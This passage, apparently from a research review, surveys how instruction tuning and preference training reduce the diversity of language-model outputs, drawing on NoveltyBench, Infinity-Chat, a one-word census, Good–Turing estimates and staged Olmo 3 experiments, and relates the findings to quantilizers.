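The Vendi score runs from 1 when all n answers are identical to n when they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, which gives a score of 1.53. The score barely responds to rare answers. If 999 of 1,000 answers are identical and one is completely different, the score is 1.008, and losing the different one would lower it only to 1.

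### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) classifies two answers as either distinct or functionally equivalent, rather than scoring how similar they are. They are distinct if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one answer. To apply this test at scale, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix.

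The classifier sorts a model's answers into classes. It compares each new answer with a random member of every existing class, and if it finds no match, the answer starts a new class. The first metric is then

distinct-k = the number of classes among k answers.

The second metric adds quality. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order, asks for another with probability p after each one, and gets nothing from a repeat:

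utility-k = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ.

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 otherwise, uᵢ is the answer's quality score from 1 to 10, and p is 0.8. The quality scores come from a reward model whose outputs the researchers rescaled to match GPT-4's ratings.

If a model gives ten answers of quality 8, utility-10 is about 1.8 when all ten are equivalent, about 3.2 when the second is new and the rest are repeats, and 8 when all ten are different. The first answer carries 22% of the total weight and the tenth only 3%, so a brilliant answer in last place adds at most 0.3 points. This weighting is sensible for a chatbot user with limited patience, but a quantilizer's operator would gladly read nine dull answers to reach a brilliant one.

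The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many valid answers, creative writing and opinions. GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT as prompts that allow many answers. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

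| Distinct answers out of 10 | Model | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.74 | Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 |
| 5.66 | Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 |
| 5.24 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 |
| 5.10 | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 |
| 3.58 | Command R7B | 3.35 |
| 3.25 | Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 |
| 3.20 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 |
| 3.03 | Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 |
| 2.88 | GPT-4o | 3.27 |
| 2.83 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 3.20 |
| 2.81 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.17 |
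| 2.79 | Command R+ | 3.08 |
| 2.68 | Command R | 2.98 |
| 2.65 | GPT-4o mini | 3.11 |
| 2.49 | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 |
| 2.25 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.64 |
| 2.04 | Claude 3 Opus | 2.67 |
| 1.94 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.50 |
| 1.85 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.73 |
| 1.76 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.36 |

For comparison, eight of the researchers each wrote one answer to each of the 100 hand-written prompts. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, sampled eight times each, were all less varied than this group, although they roughly matched it when told to give a different answer from their earlier ones. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, GPT-4o gave suggestions that included Silver Mist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist, while the people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. All eight people worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably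 vary more. The researchers point out that one person asked the same question eight times would mostly repeat one answer, so the comparison shows that a model is less varied than a group, but not that it is less varied than one person.

Larger models in a family tended to be less varied. Distinct answers fell from 5.66 to 3.03 between the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models, and from 6.74 to 3.20 in Llama 3. However, GPT-4o gave more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama gave more than the 70-billion one. Some of the small models' variety also added little utility. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of any model but a lower utility than most of the larger Llama models. Gemma 2 2B, however, had both more distinct answers and a higher utility than the larger Gemma models, whose quality scores did not make up for their lower variety on this benchmark.

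Classifier errors make these scores less accurate. If the classifier split true duplicates 20% of the time, a model that gave the same answer ten times would score about 2 instead of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 1.76 suggests that such errors are rarer than that. The scores do replicate. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a rerun in a public library of model tests, measured 2.62 distinct answers for GPT-4o mini in December 2025, against 2.65 originally. The official leaderboard on NoveltyBench's website lists every model exactly 1.00 higher than the paper does, but the rerun supports the paper's figures.

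The NoveltyBench leaderboard has added no model since March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which tabulates models' results on several creativity benchmarks, has no NoveltyBench score for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Evidence on current models has to come from other tests.

### Infinity-Chat and the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to ChatGPT. More than half are requests for creative content, and 15% are requests for ideas. For each of 100 queries from the set, they drew 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, and they reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

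Individual models often repeated themselves. In 79% of combinations of model and query, the 50 answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, run at temperature 2, 61% of answer pairs were still above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same sentence. The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight different models on average.

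How surprising these numbers are depends on the baseline. Random pairs of answers to different queries score between 0.1 and 0.2, but such pairs don't share a topic, and the October 2026 revision of the paper describes them as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the original data to build a stricter baseline from answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but a large part of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

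Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly by having a language model label what each answer to "Write a metaphor involving time" compares time to. A river appeared in 90% of the 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Weaving appeared in only 3%, although the original paper had described rivers and weavers as the two main clusters. A long tail of other comparisons brought the total to 144, or 78 without one model that answered with long lists. In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 other models, a river appeared in 81%. Of the 37 comparisons in that sample, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85%.

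The sampling settings also exclude some rare answers. Jiang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9. At each step, this method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and discards the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token at any point can't appear, however many samples the tester draws. Qiu and colleagues used the same setting, as did Schaeffer and colleagues for their new sample. The setting is reasonable for studying what users see, but it removes some of the outputs that a study of rare answers needs to count. NoveltyBench doesn't have this problem, because it used ordinary random sampling.

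### Ratings of answers that divide people

Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human judgements, which are relevant to how well a quantilizer can rank outputs. For each of 50 queries, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings) and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers (12,500 comparisons). Jiang and colleagues then checked how well automatic scores tracked the average human rating. They tested six reward models, four AI judges and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers.

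All three kinds of score tracked human ratings less well on answers that people rated about equally good on average, and on answers that people disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn mainly from clearer cases, where most people agree that one answer is better. People may well disagree about an unusual story or argument, so a reward model's ranking may be least reliable for the outputs that a quantilizer should pick out. This unreliability could also explain some of the losses described in the previous section, since training on the reward model's scores would arbitrarily favour one of several equally good answers.

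Part of the drop is a statistical effect, though. If all the answers in a subset have nearly the same average rating, the remaining differences are largely noise from the choice of 25 raters, and even an excellent scorer would correlate poorly with them. Disagreement among raters makes the averages noisier too. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models underrate divisive answers on balance, or by how much. The answers also came from ordinary small samples, so few of them can have been very rare. The finding still matters at a quantilizer's cutoff, where the competing outputs have similar scores by construction.

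Adding more AI judges may not help much. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 model setups picked out of 120 web documents with those that real readers had highlighted for their own purposes. The median agreement was 0.093 between two models and 0.040 between two people. The median between models rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Picking sentences is a different task from rating answers, but the result suggests that a panel of recent models provides fewer independent judgments than its size implies.

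### The 2026 census of one-word answers

The most informative 2026 survey of convergence is Parikh's *The One-Word Census*. It asked 105 models 96 questions, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and include current systems from Anthropic, Google, xAI and the main Chinese labs.

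Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. When a model doesn't give the most common answer, it usually gives the same second choice as the others. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

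Each model also gets a score for how unusual its answers are. For one answer it is

surprisal = −log₂[(count + 1)/(total + V)],

where count is how often the other models gave that answer, total is the number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers. Each extra bit means that the answer is half as common among the other models. With a total of 832 and, say, 20 different trees, "oak" scores about 0.1 bits and a tree that no other model named scores nearly 10. The model's score is the average over all its answers.

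Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest average, at 5.30 bits, followed by lightly tuned or persona-tuned models such as Hermes 4 70B (3.68). The large labs' assistants were near the bottom, including GPT-6 Astra (1.41), Claude Fable 5.1 (1.30), Gemini 3.8 Flash (1.20) and Claude Opus 4.5, which came last (1.00). Twenty-seven of the models gave only answers that at least one other model also gave. Of 22 checked answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid, and most of the others belonged to the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

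Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with published surveys in which people listed examples of each category, counting only each person's first answer. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Models also almost never gave some answers that were popular with people. Orange was 14% of people's first answers for fruit but only 3 of 828 model answers. The gap is large, although the tasks differ because the people, American undergraduates from around 2004, were writing lists. When each model gets a single vote, which removes the effect of repeated sampling, the effective number of answers over 14 categories is 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

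Models are becoming more alike on some measures but not on others. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the embedding distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat queries it barely changed, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Parikh found that unusual answers became rarer over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, structure and style. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on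 14 of the 21 that did. The trend within models is more relevant to quantilizers, because a quantilizer normally samples from one model.

### How far into the tail these tests see

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many primes gave only Euclid's classical proof, although many others exist. Whether this means the models have lost the other proofs depends on how many times they were asked.

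An answer with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for the sample sizes of the main benchmarks and for a much larger sample.

| Probability of the answer | 8 samples (census) | 10 samples (NoveltyBench) | 50 samples (Infinity-Chat) | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 10% | 39% | 100% |
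| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 14% |

Solved for probability, the same formula gives the highest probability that an unseen answer could still have. If an answer is missing from 10 samples, the tester can rule out only probabilities above 26%, at 95% confidence. After 50 samples the limit is 5.8%, and for larger numbers of samples, n, it is roughly 3/n. Measuring an answer's probability takes more samples than finding the answer once. To estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within about 20%, a tester would need about 100 hits, which would take about 100,000 samples.

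Pooling answers across prompts could reveal a large fall in average coverage, even though a benchmark of this size could not detect one on any single prompt. NoveltyBench draws 11,000 answers from each model in total. If one in 1,000 answers to every prompt belonged to G, the pooled data would contain about 11 members of G. After a twentyfold fall in coverage, the expected number would be about 0.5.

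The obstacle is recognising the 11 answers. A grader that wrongly passed one answer in 100 would add 110 false positives. The existing metrics don't single out exceptional answers. Distinct-k counts a brilliant answer and a bad one equally, and utility-k averages reward-model scores that stop at 10, with most of the weight on the first few answers.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. It goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the total probability of all the answers that have not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimate of it, in the plain form given by *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), is

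missing mass ≈ (number of answers seen exactly once) / (number of samples).

Suppose that of 50 metaphors for time, 40 compare it to a river, 4 to a thief and 3 to a weaver, and the other 3 make comparisons that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next metaphor will be new is 3/50, or 6%. In NoveltyBench's printed examples, eight people each named a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Six names came up once and Maryam Mirzakhani came up twice, so the estimated chance of a new name is 75%. Five answers from GPT-4o contained Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once, which gives 20%. Both figures are rough because the samples are so small.

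The method works because answers seen once and answers not seen at all have similar probabilities. An answer with probability p has a chance p(1 − p)ⁿ of being absent from n samples and then appearing in the next one. Its expected contribution to the Good–Turing estimate is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to one for a rare answer. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/n.

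Two projects have applied these ideas to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version that projects how many new items a larger sample would contain. It estimates how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model can name from how often each one appears in the model's answers. The observed answers typically contained only 20% to 50% of the estimated total, and including the unseen part changed the ranking of models. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) corrects for a bias in comparing models on equal numbers of samples. Such samples capture most of a repetitive model's possible answers but only part of a varied model's, which makes the varied model look worse than it is. The paper estimates how much of each model's probability the observed claims account for, then discards claims until every model's share matches the lowest one.

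These results suggest that small samples understate what models can produce, but they concern factual knowledge, not outstanding work. For a quantilizer, the missing mass gives an upper limit on the total probability of good answers that have not appeared. If 30 answers appear exactly once in 3,000 samples, the estimated missing mass is 1%, so the unseen members of G could have a combined probability anywhere from zero to about 1%. That range includes both one in 1,000 and one in 20,000. For the upper limit to fall below one in 1,000, fewer than three answers could appear exactly once in the sample. The estimate also depends on reliably identifying equivalent answers, since an equivalence classifier that mistakes a duplicate for a new answer creates a false single appearance.

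### Why these benchmarks can't blame tuning

A released assistant differs from a pretrained model in its training and in how its provider runs it, and two assistants may also differ in size, data and age. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues suspect that alignment training reduces variety, and the theory in the previous section gives good reasons to think so, but their benchmark didn't test this because all 20 models were tuned. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the convergence open and list testing pretrained models as future work.

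Pretraining is a plausible alternative cause. Comparing time to a river is ancient and common, so a model that faithfully imitated human writing would do it often. Word frequency alone does not explain the repetition. Parikh calculated that a program choosing among the models' answers in proportion to their frequency in text would give the models' favourite answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 vegetables were potatoes. But pretrained models learn much more than word frequencies, and one of them might also favour carrots when asked to name a vegetable.

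A released model's conformity also depends partly on settings that an operator could change without retraining. Many current models reason before they answer. Among 25 models in the census that let users turn reasoning off, the average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off.

DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but v3.2 had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. While v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and scored 1.61 bits, v3.2 did so in only 7 categories and scored 3.23 bits, the third highest in the census. Later training can evidently widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it. Without the pretrained model's own answers, however, it is unclear whether v3-0324 had lost any variety or v3.2 had recovered it.

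## Controlled comparisons of models before and after tuning

Experiments that compare models before and after tuning show that tuning itself makes answers more alike. In the most detailed experiment, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished Olmo 3 assistants kept little more than a third of the pretrained model's variety in meaning. How much variety a model loses, and at which stage, depends on the training data and the task. Some of the loss comes from wrong answers disappearing, but on most tasks the correct answers also become more alike. Most of the experiments draw only 16 answers per prompt, so they provide much less information about rare answers.

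### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Later studies borrowed much of their method from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). The paper compares three systems for summarizing Reddit posts, all built from Meta's pretrained LLaMA 7B. The SFT system learned from about 120,000 posts with summaries. The RLHF system started from the SFT model and trained further against a reward model, which had learned from about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The best-of-16 system used the same reward model to pick one of 16 samples from the SFT model, with no further training. Including it helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of training on its scores.

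Kirk and colleagues tested generalization by having GPT-4 compare each system's summaries with reference summaries, first for Reddit posts and then for news articles, which were not in the training data. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on both, and RLHF did better than SFT. But all three did worse on news by a similar amount, so RLHF outperformed SFT without being more robust to the change. The stronger evidence for RLHF came from a separate test of general instruction following, which used publicly released models. On instructions with several steps that built on one another, RLHF held up much better than SFT.

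Kirk and colleagues then drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in wording and in embedding distance, but they contradicted one another about as often, as measured by an inference classifier. Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each post and measured how much these differed from one another. The RLHF model's were slightly more alike than the SFT model's, even though the posts were unrelated. The RLHF model had apparently drifted toward one writing style that it used for every post.

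Best-of-16 showed no such drift. Its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as SFT's in wording and meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain the drift. This is encouraging for quantilizers, since selecting with a reward model preserved some variety that training on it removed. However, RLHF may have moved the distribution further than best-of-16, which can move it by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8. The comparison of summaries for a single post also left out best-of-16.

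Kirk and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between generalization and diversity, and suspect that it is partly unavoidable and partly a fault of current methods. Reward training may cause it by reinforcing ways of answering that score well on many different prompts, and so are likely to work on unfamiliar ones, while eliminating approaches that succeed only occasionally. Best-of-16 suggests that the trade-off is not fixed, since it produced better summaries than RLHF in both domains without the drift in style, although it needs 16 times as many samples.

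Increasing the KL penalty coefficient lowered both the quality of the summaries and their diversity for a single post. The formula for the optimum predicts that a stronger penalty brings the model closer to the SFT model, which was more varied, so training evidently did not reach that optimum.

The main gap in this study is that it compared diversity only with the SFT model, not the pretrained model, so it shows how much RLHF adds to the loss but not the total loss. The diversity result also comes from summarization alone. Early tests on the instruction-following models found no clear difference, possibly because the measures are better suited to short texts.

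### New subject matter and AI-written examples

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, examined this trade-off with newer models and more training methods. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. An AI judge compared its summaries with human-written ones. The diversity test again used 16 summaries of each of 500 articles. PPO and GRPO in the table are reinforcement learning algorithms that train against a reward model. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

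| Training | Wins against human summaries of news | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 36% | 0.46 |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 58% | 0.24 |
| SFT and PPO on Reddit | 60% | 0.21 |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 59% | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 57% | 0.31 |
| SFT on AI-written news summaries | 83% | 0.07 |
| SFT and GRPO on AI-written news summaries | 80% | 0.25 |

Preference training on Reddit data made the news summaries better but less varied, in line with the earlier study. PPO and GRPO produced summaries of nearly equal quality, winning about equally often, but GRPO's were much more diverse. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect how much variety a model loses for a given improvement in quality.

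The AI-written summaries had a larger effect than any algorithm. A bigger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote up to three summaries of each news article, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model then had the highest win rate in the table, but its summaries had almost no variety in meaning. After this kind of training, about 10% of a model's summaries followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%, compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries. The AI judge didn't penalize this, because each summary reads well on its own. If a quantilizer used such a judge as its utility function U, its operator would also have no sign of the loss.

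Karouzos and colleagues say PPO and GRPO preserved variety in this setting. By their description, however, both algorithms started from the model just trained on the AI-written summaries, and that model's embedding distance was 0.07. If so, GRPO more than tripled the model's variety while keeping most of its quality.

The same study provides some evidence about harm, and therefore about a quantilizer's expected cost C. On prompts about violence and physical harm, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 67% of the pretrained Llama model's answers. After training on safe AI-written answers, it flagged fewer than 5% under every method except PPO, which is at least a thirteenfold reduction. If C fell by the same factor, C/g would improve even if tuning made good answers ten times rarer. This reading is optimistic because the tool detects fairly obvious harm, while C covers all the harm that U does not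 measure. The tool also counts a refusal as safe, although it may be useless.

### Simulated people, random numbers and poems

Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants, which requires the model to imitate a varied group. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested this with populations of simulated individuals in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. Their measure compares how much each individual's answers vary with how much answers vary across the population. Simulated people could give varied answers because each one answers at random or because each has a stable view that differs from the others', and only the latter resembles a human population.

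On two subjects with detailed human data, no model was as diverse as people. Models with preference training were generally less diverse than counterparts that had only been fine-tuned on instructions. Like the study of Reddit summaries, this comparison isolates one part of tuning. It also matters for the common workaround of asking a tuned model to answer as many different people. If the simulated people give similar answers, the workaround will recover less variety than the number of personas suggests.

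*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. These were Meta's assistant and three stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe.

In a test with 1,500 requests per model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the pretrained models spread their choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The tuned models had a much stronger preference for 7, and Meta's assistant chose it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the tuned models' choices were roughly ten or more times as uneven. Tuning exaggerated an existing preference, as the theory of typicality bias predicts.

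The tuned models also repeated numbers too rarely when generating random sequences, as people do. Their sequences of ten random numbers most often had no repeats, which occurs in only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind. The pretrained models' sequences most often had three repeats, as truly random sequences do.

West and Potts then had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent with access to the model's probabilities searched the place it was most likely to choose. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and a perfectly random player would average about 71.

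| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34 | 51 |
| Tulu after SFT | −18 | 6 |
| Tulu after SFT and DPO | −50 | −30 |
| Tulu after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −55 | −34 |
| Meta's assistant | −13 | −38 |

Most of the decline came from SFT and DPO, and reinforcement learning added little. The pretrained models also did best at rock-paper-scissors. But these games test unpredictability rather than the ability to have good ideas, since a player can hide perfectly by rolling a die.

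A poetry contest came closer to what a quantilizer needs. The 70B pretrained model and two tuned versions wrote four-line poems on everyday topics such as coffee and sleep. For each of four topics, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five from each model. Separate contests ranked the poems by originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The pretrained model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics, but never the most pleasant one. A model chosen in advance would win all four originality contests by luck about 1% of the time.

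The overall preference results are weak evidence that the pretrained model occasionally writes excellent poems. Its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models, but one of them was the overall favourite on its topic. A quantilizer could exploit a model with a poor average and occasional excellent outputs. However, one win in four is about what chance would give, and each poem took part in only about eight comparisons.

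In the contest, people's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on these preferences would be unlikely to score poems highly for their originality. According to the theory, training on such scores makes original poems rarer unless they are also pleasant.

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, covering the whole training sequence: the pretrained model, the three successive stages of both Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, code and mathematics to stories and questions on contested topics. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task. Unlike in the benchmarks of released assistants, differences in size or pretraining can't explain the results, because all the models descend from the same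 pretrained model.

The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On every task, Think lost more variety in SFT than in any other stage, from 45% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, to 80% on one set of news summaries. Instruct lost less than Think in SFT and more in DPO. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will do, Instruct lost 9% in SFT and another 63% in DPO. DPO had little effect on Think, probably because little variety was left to remove.

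Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Think's example answers came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. The stock phrases that Llama picked up from a single teacher support this explanation, as does the theory of SFT, which predicts that a model will match the range of its examples.

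The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, however. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, so Instruct's −38% combines a 62% loss with a later recovery of 24 points. The two sets of examples also differed in content and format, not only in how many models wrote them. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the pretrained model on answers to the same prompts, using answers written by two models for one copy and by many models for the other.

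The recovery shows that further training can increase the variety of a model's answers after it has narrowed. But the model learned the new variety from new examples, and there is no evidence in the data that it regained the answers it had lost. A rare, excellent answer could easily stay lost if none of the people who wrote the new examples produced it.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the pretrained model's variety, but most of them improved much less than Think. On GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, they solved 50% to 61% per attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. An AI judge showed almost no preference between their stories and the pretrained model's. Their training rewarded maths, code, instruction following or a general mix, but never story quality specifically. Much of their variety may therefore have survived because training changed the models so little.

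One RL-Zero model did improve greatly on one task, the HumanEval programming problems. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5% of them per attempt, compared with 1.6% for the pretrained model. Its average embedding distance on these problems also rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. The distance among its correct programs was only 0.07, however, so an average over all answers can hide how similar the correct ones are.

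### Removing the written reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could conceivably lead them to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer directly. The researchers measured only the final answers, both with and without the reasoning.

They concluded that removing the reasoning does not recover diversity. On GSM8K, diversity measured by average distance hardly changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. On geometry problems, both accuracy and diversity fell. The narrowing seems to come from what the model has learned rather than the format of its answers.

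The claim that diversity did not recover on any task is too strong. In their own scores, diversity rose considerably on all three summarization tasks without the reasoning. For Reddit posts it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the pretrained model's 0.35. But the share of Reddit summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, and on one set of news articles it fell from 98% to 50%. The added variety probably includes many kinds of bad summary, so the practical conclusion still holds.

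The Olmo experiment and Parikh's census measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. The census, in which current models gave more unusual one-word answers with reasoning turned off, scored how rare a model's answer was among other models' answers. The Olmo experiment measured how much one model's longer answers differed from each other.

### Removed errors and narrowing among correct answers

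A model that stops making mistakes will look less diverse, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this from a loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers. They computed the average embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers (Dₐ) and once over only the correct ones (D꜀). The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is then

narrowing share = (fall in D꜀) / (fall in Dₐ).

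On GSM8K, diversity among all answers (Dₐ) fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the pretrained model to 0.078 in the Instruct model. Diversity among correct answers (D꜀) fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. About 65% of the lost diversity was therefore narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from fewer mistakes.

The paper's text gives the share as 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of basic Python problems) and under 10% on HumanEval. Shares calculated from the paper's scores for Instruct are somewhat different.

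| Task | Dₐ, pretrained to Instruct | D꜀, pretrained to Instruct | Narrowing share from these scores | Share stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
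| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Only the disagreement on MBPP changes the conclusion. If narrowing accounts for 38% of the loss there, as the text states, then most of the loss was removed errors. The printed scores instead imply that narrowing accounts for 62%. That leaves 38% for removed errors, so the text may have reported that share by mistake.

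The differences between tasks make sense. IFEval sets formal requirements that many different texts can satisfy, so the pretrained model's acceptable answers varied widely, and tuning made them more alike. On HumanEval, nearly all the pretrained model's variety came from programs that didn't work.

The HumanEval figure is less reliable than it looks, though. Only 1.6% of the pretrained model's attempts were correct, or about 42 programs across 164 problems. D꜀ can only be calculated for problems with at least two correct answers, so the pretrained model's figure comes from at most about 20 problems, while the tuned models' figures come from nearly the whole test. A milder version of this problem affects every task, because the pretrained model's correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems.

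Reinforcement learning caused some of the narrowing among correct answers. On GSM8K, the last stage of Instruct's training cut D꜀ from 0.137 to 0.074. This stage rewarded all correct answers equally, which according to the theory does not favor one over another, but its objective also had no KL penalty to preserve variety. The RL-Zero models were trained with the same kind of reward and kept a D꜀ of 0.11 to 0.14 on this task, close to the pretrained model's 0.135.

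Diversity among correct answers has some practical value. On algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without reasoning were about equally accurate, at 49%, but RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved accuracy by 15 points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for the Think model. However, this method discards rare answers, which may be the ones a quantilizer is meant to find.

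For a quantilizer, the effect of narrowing depends on the set G of good enough outputs. If G contains every correct answer to a maths problem, tuning clearly helps because it makes correct answers more common. If G contains only unusually elegant solutions, a fall in D꜀ is concerning but does not prove that coverage fell, since diversity and coverage can change independently.

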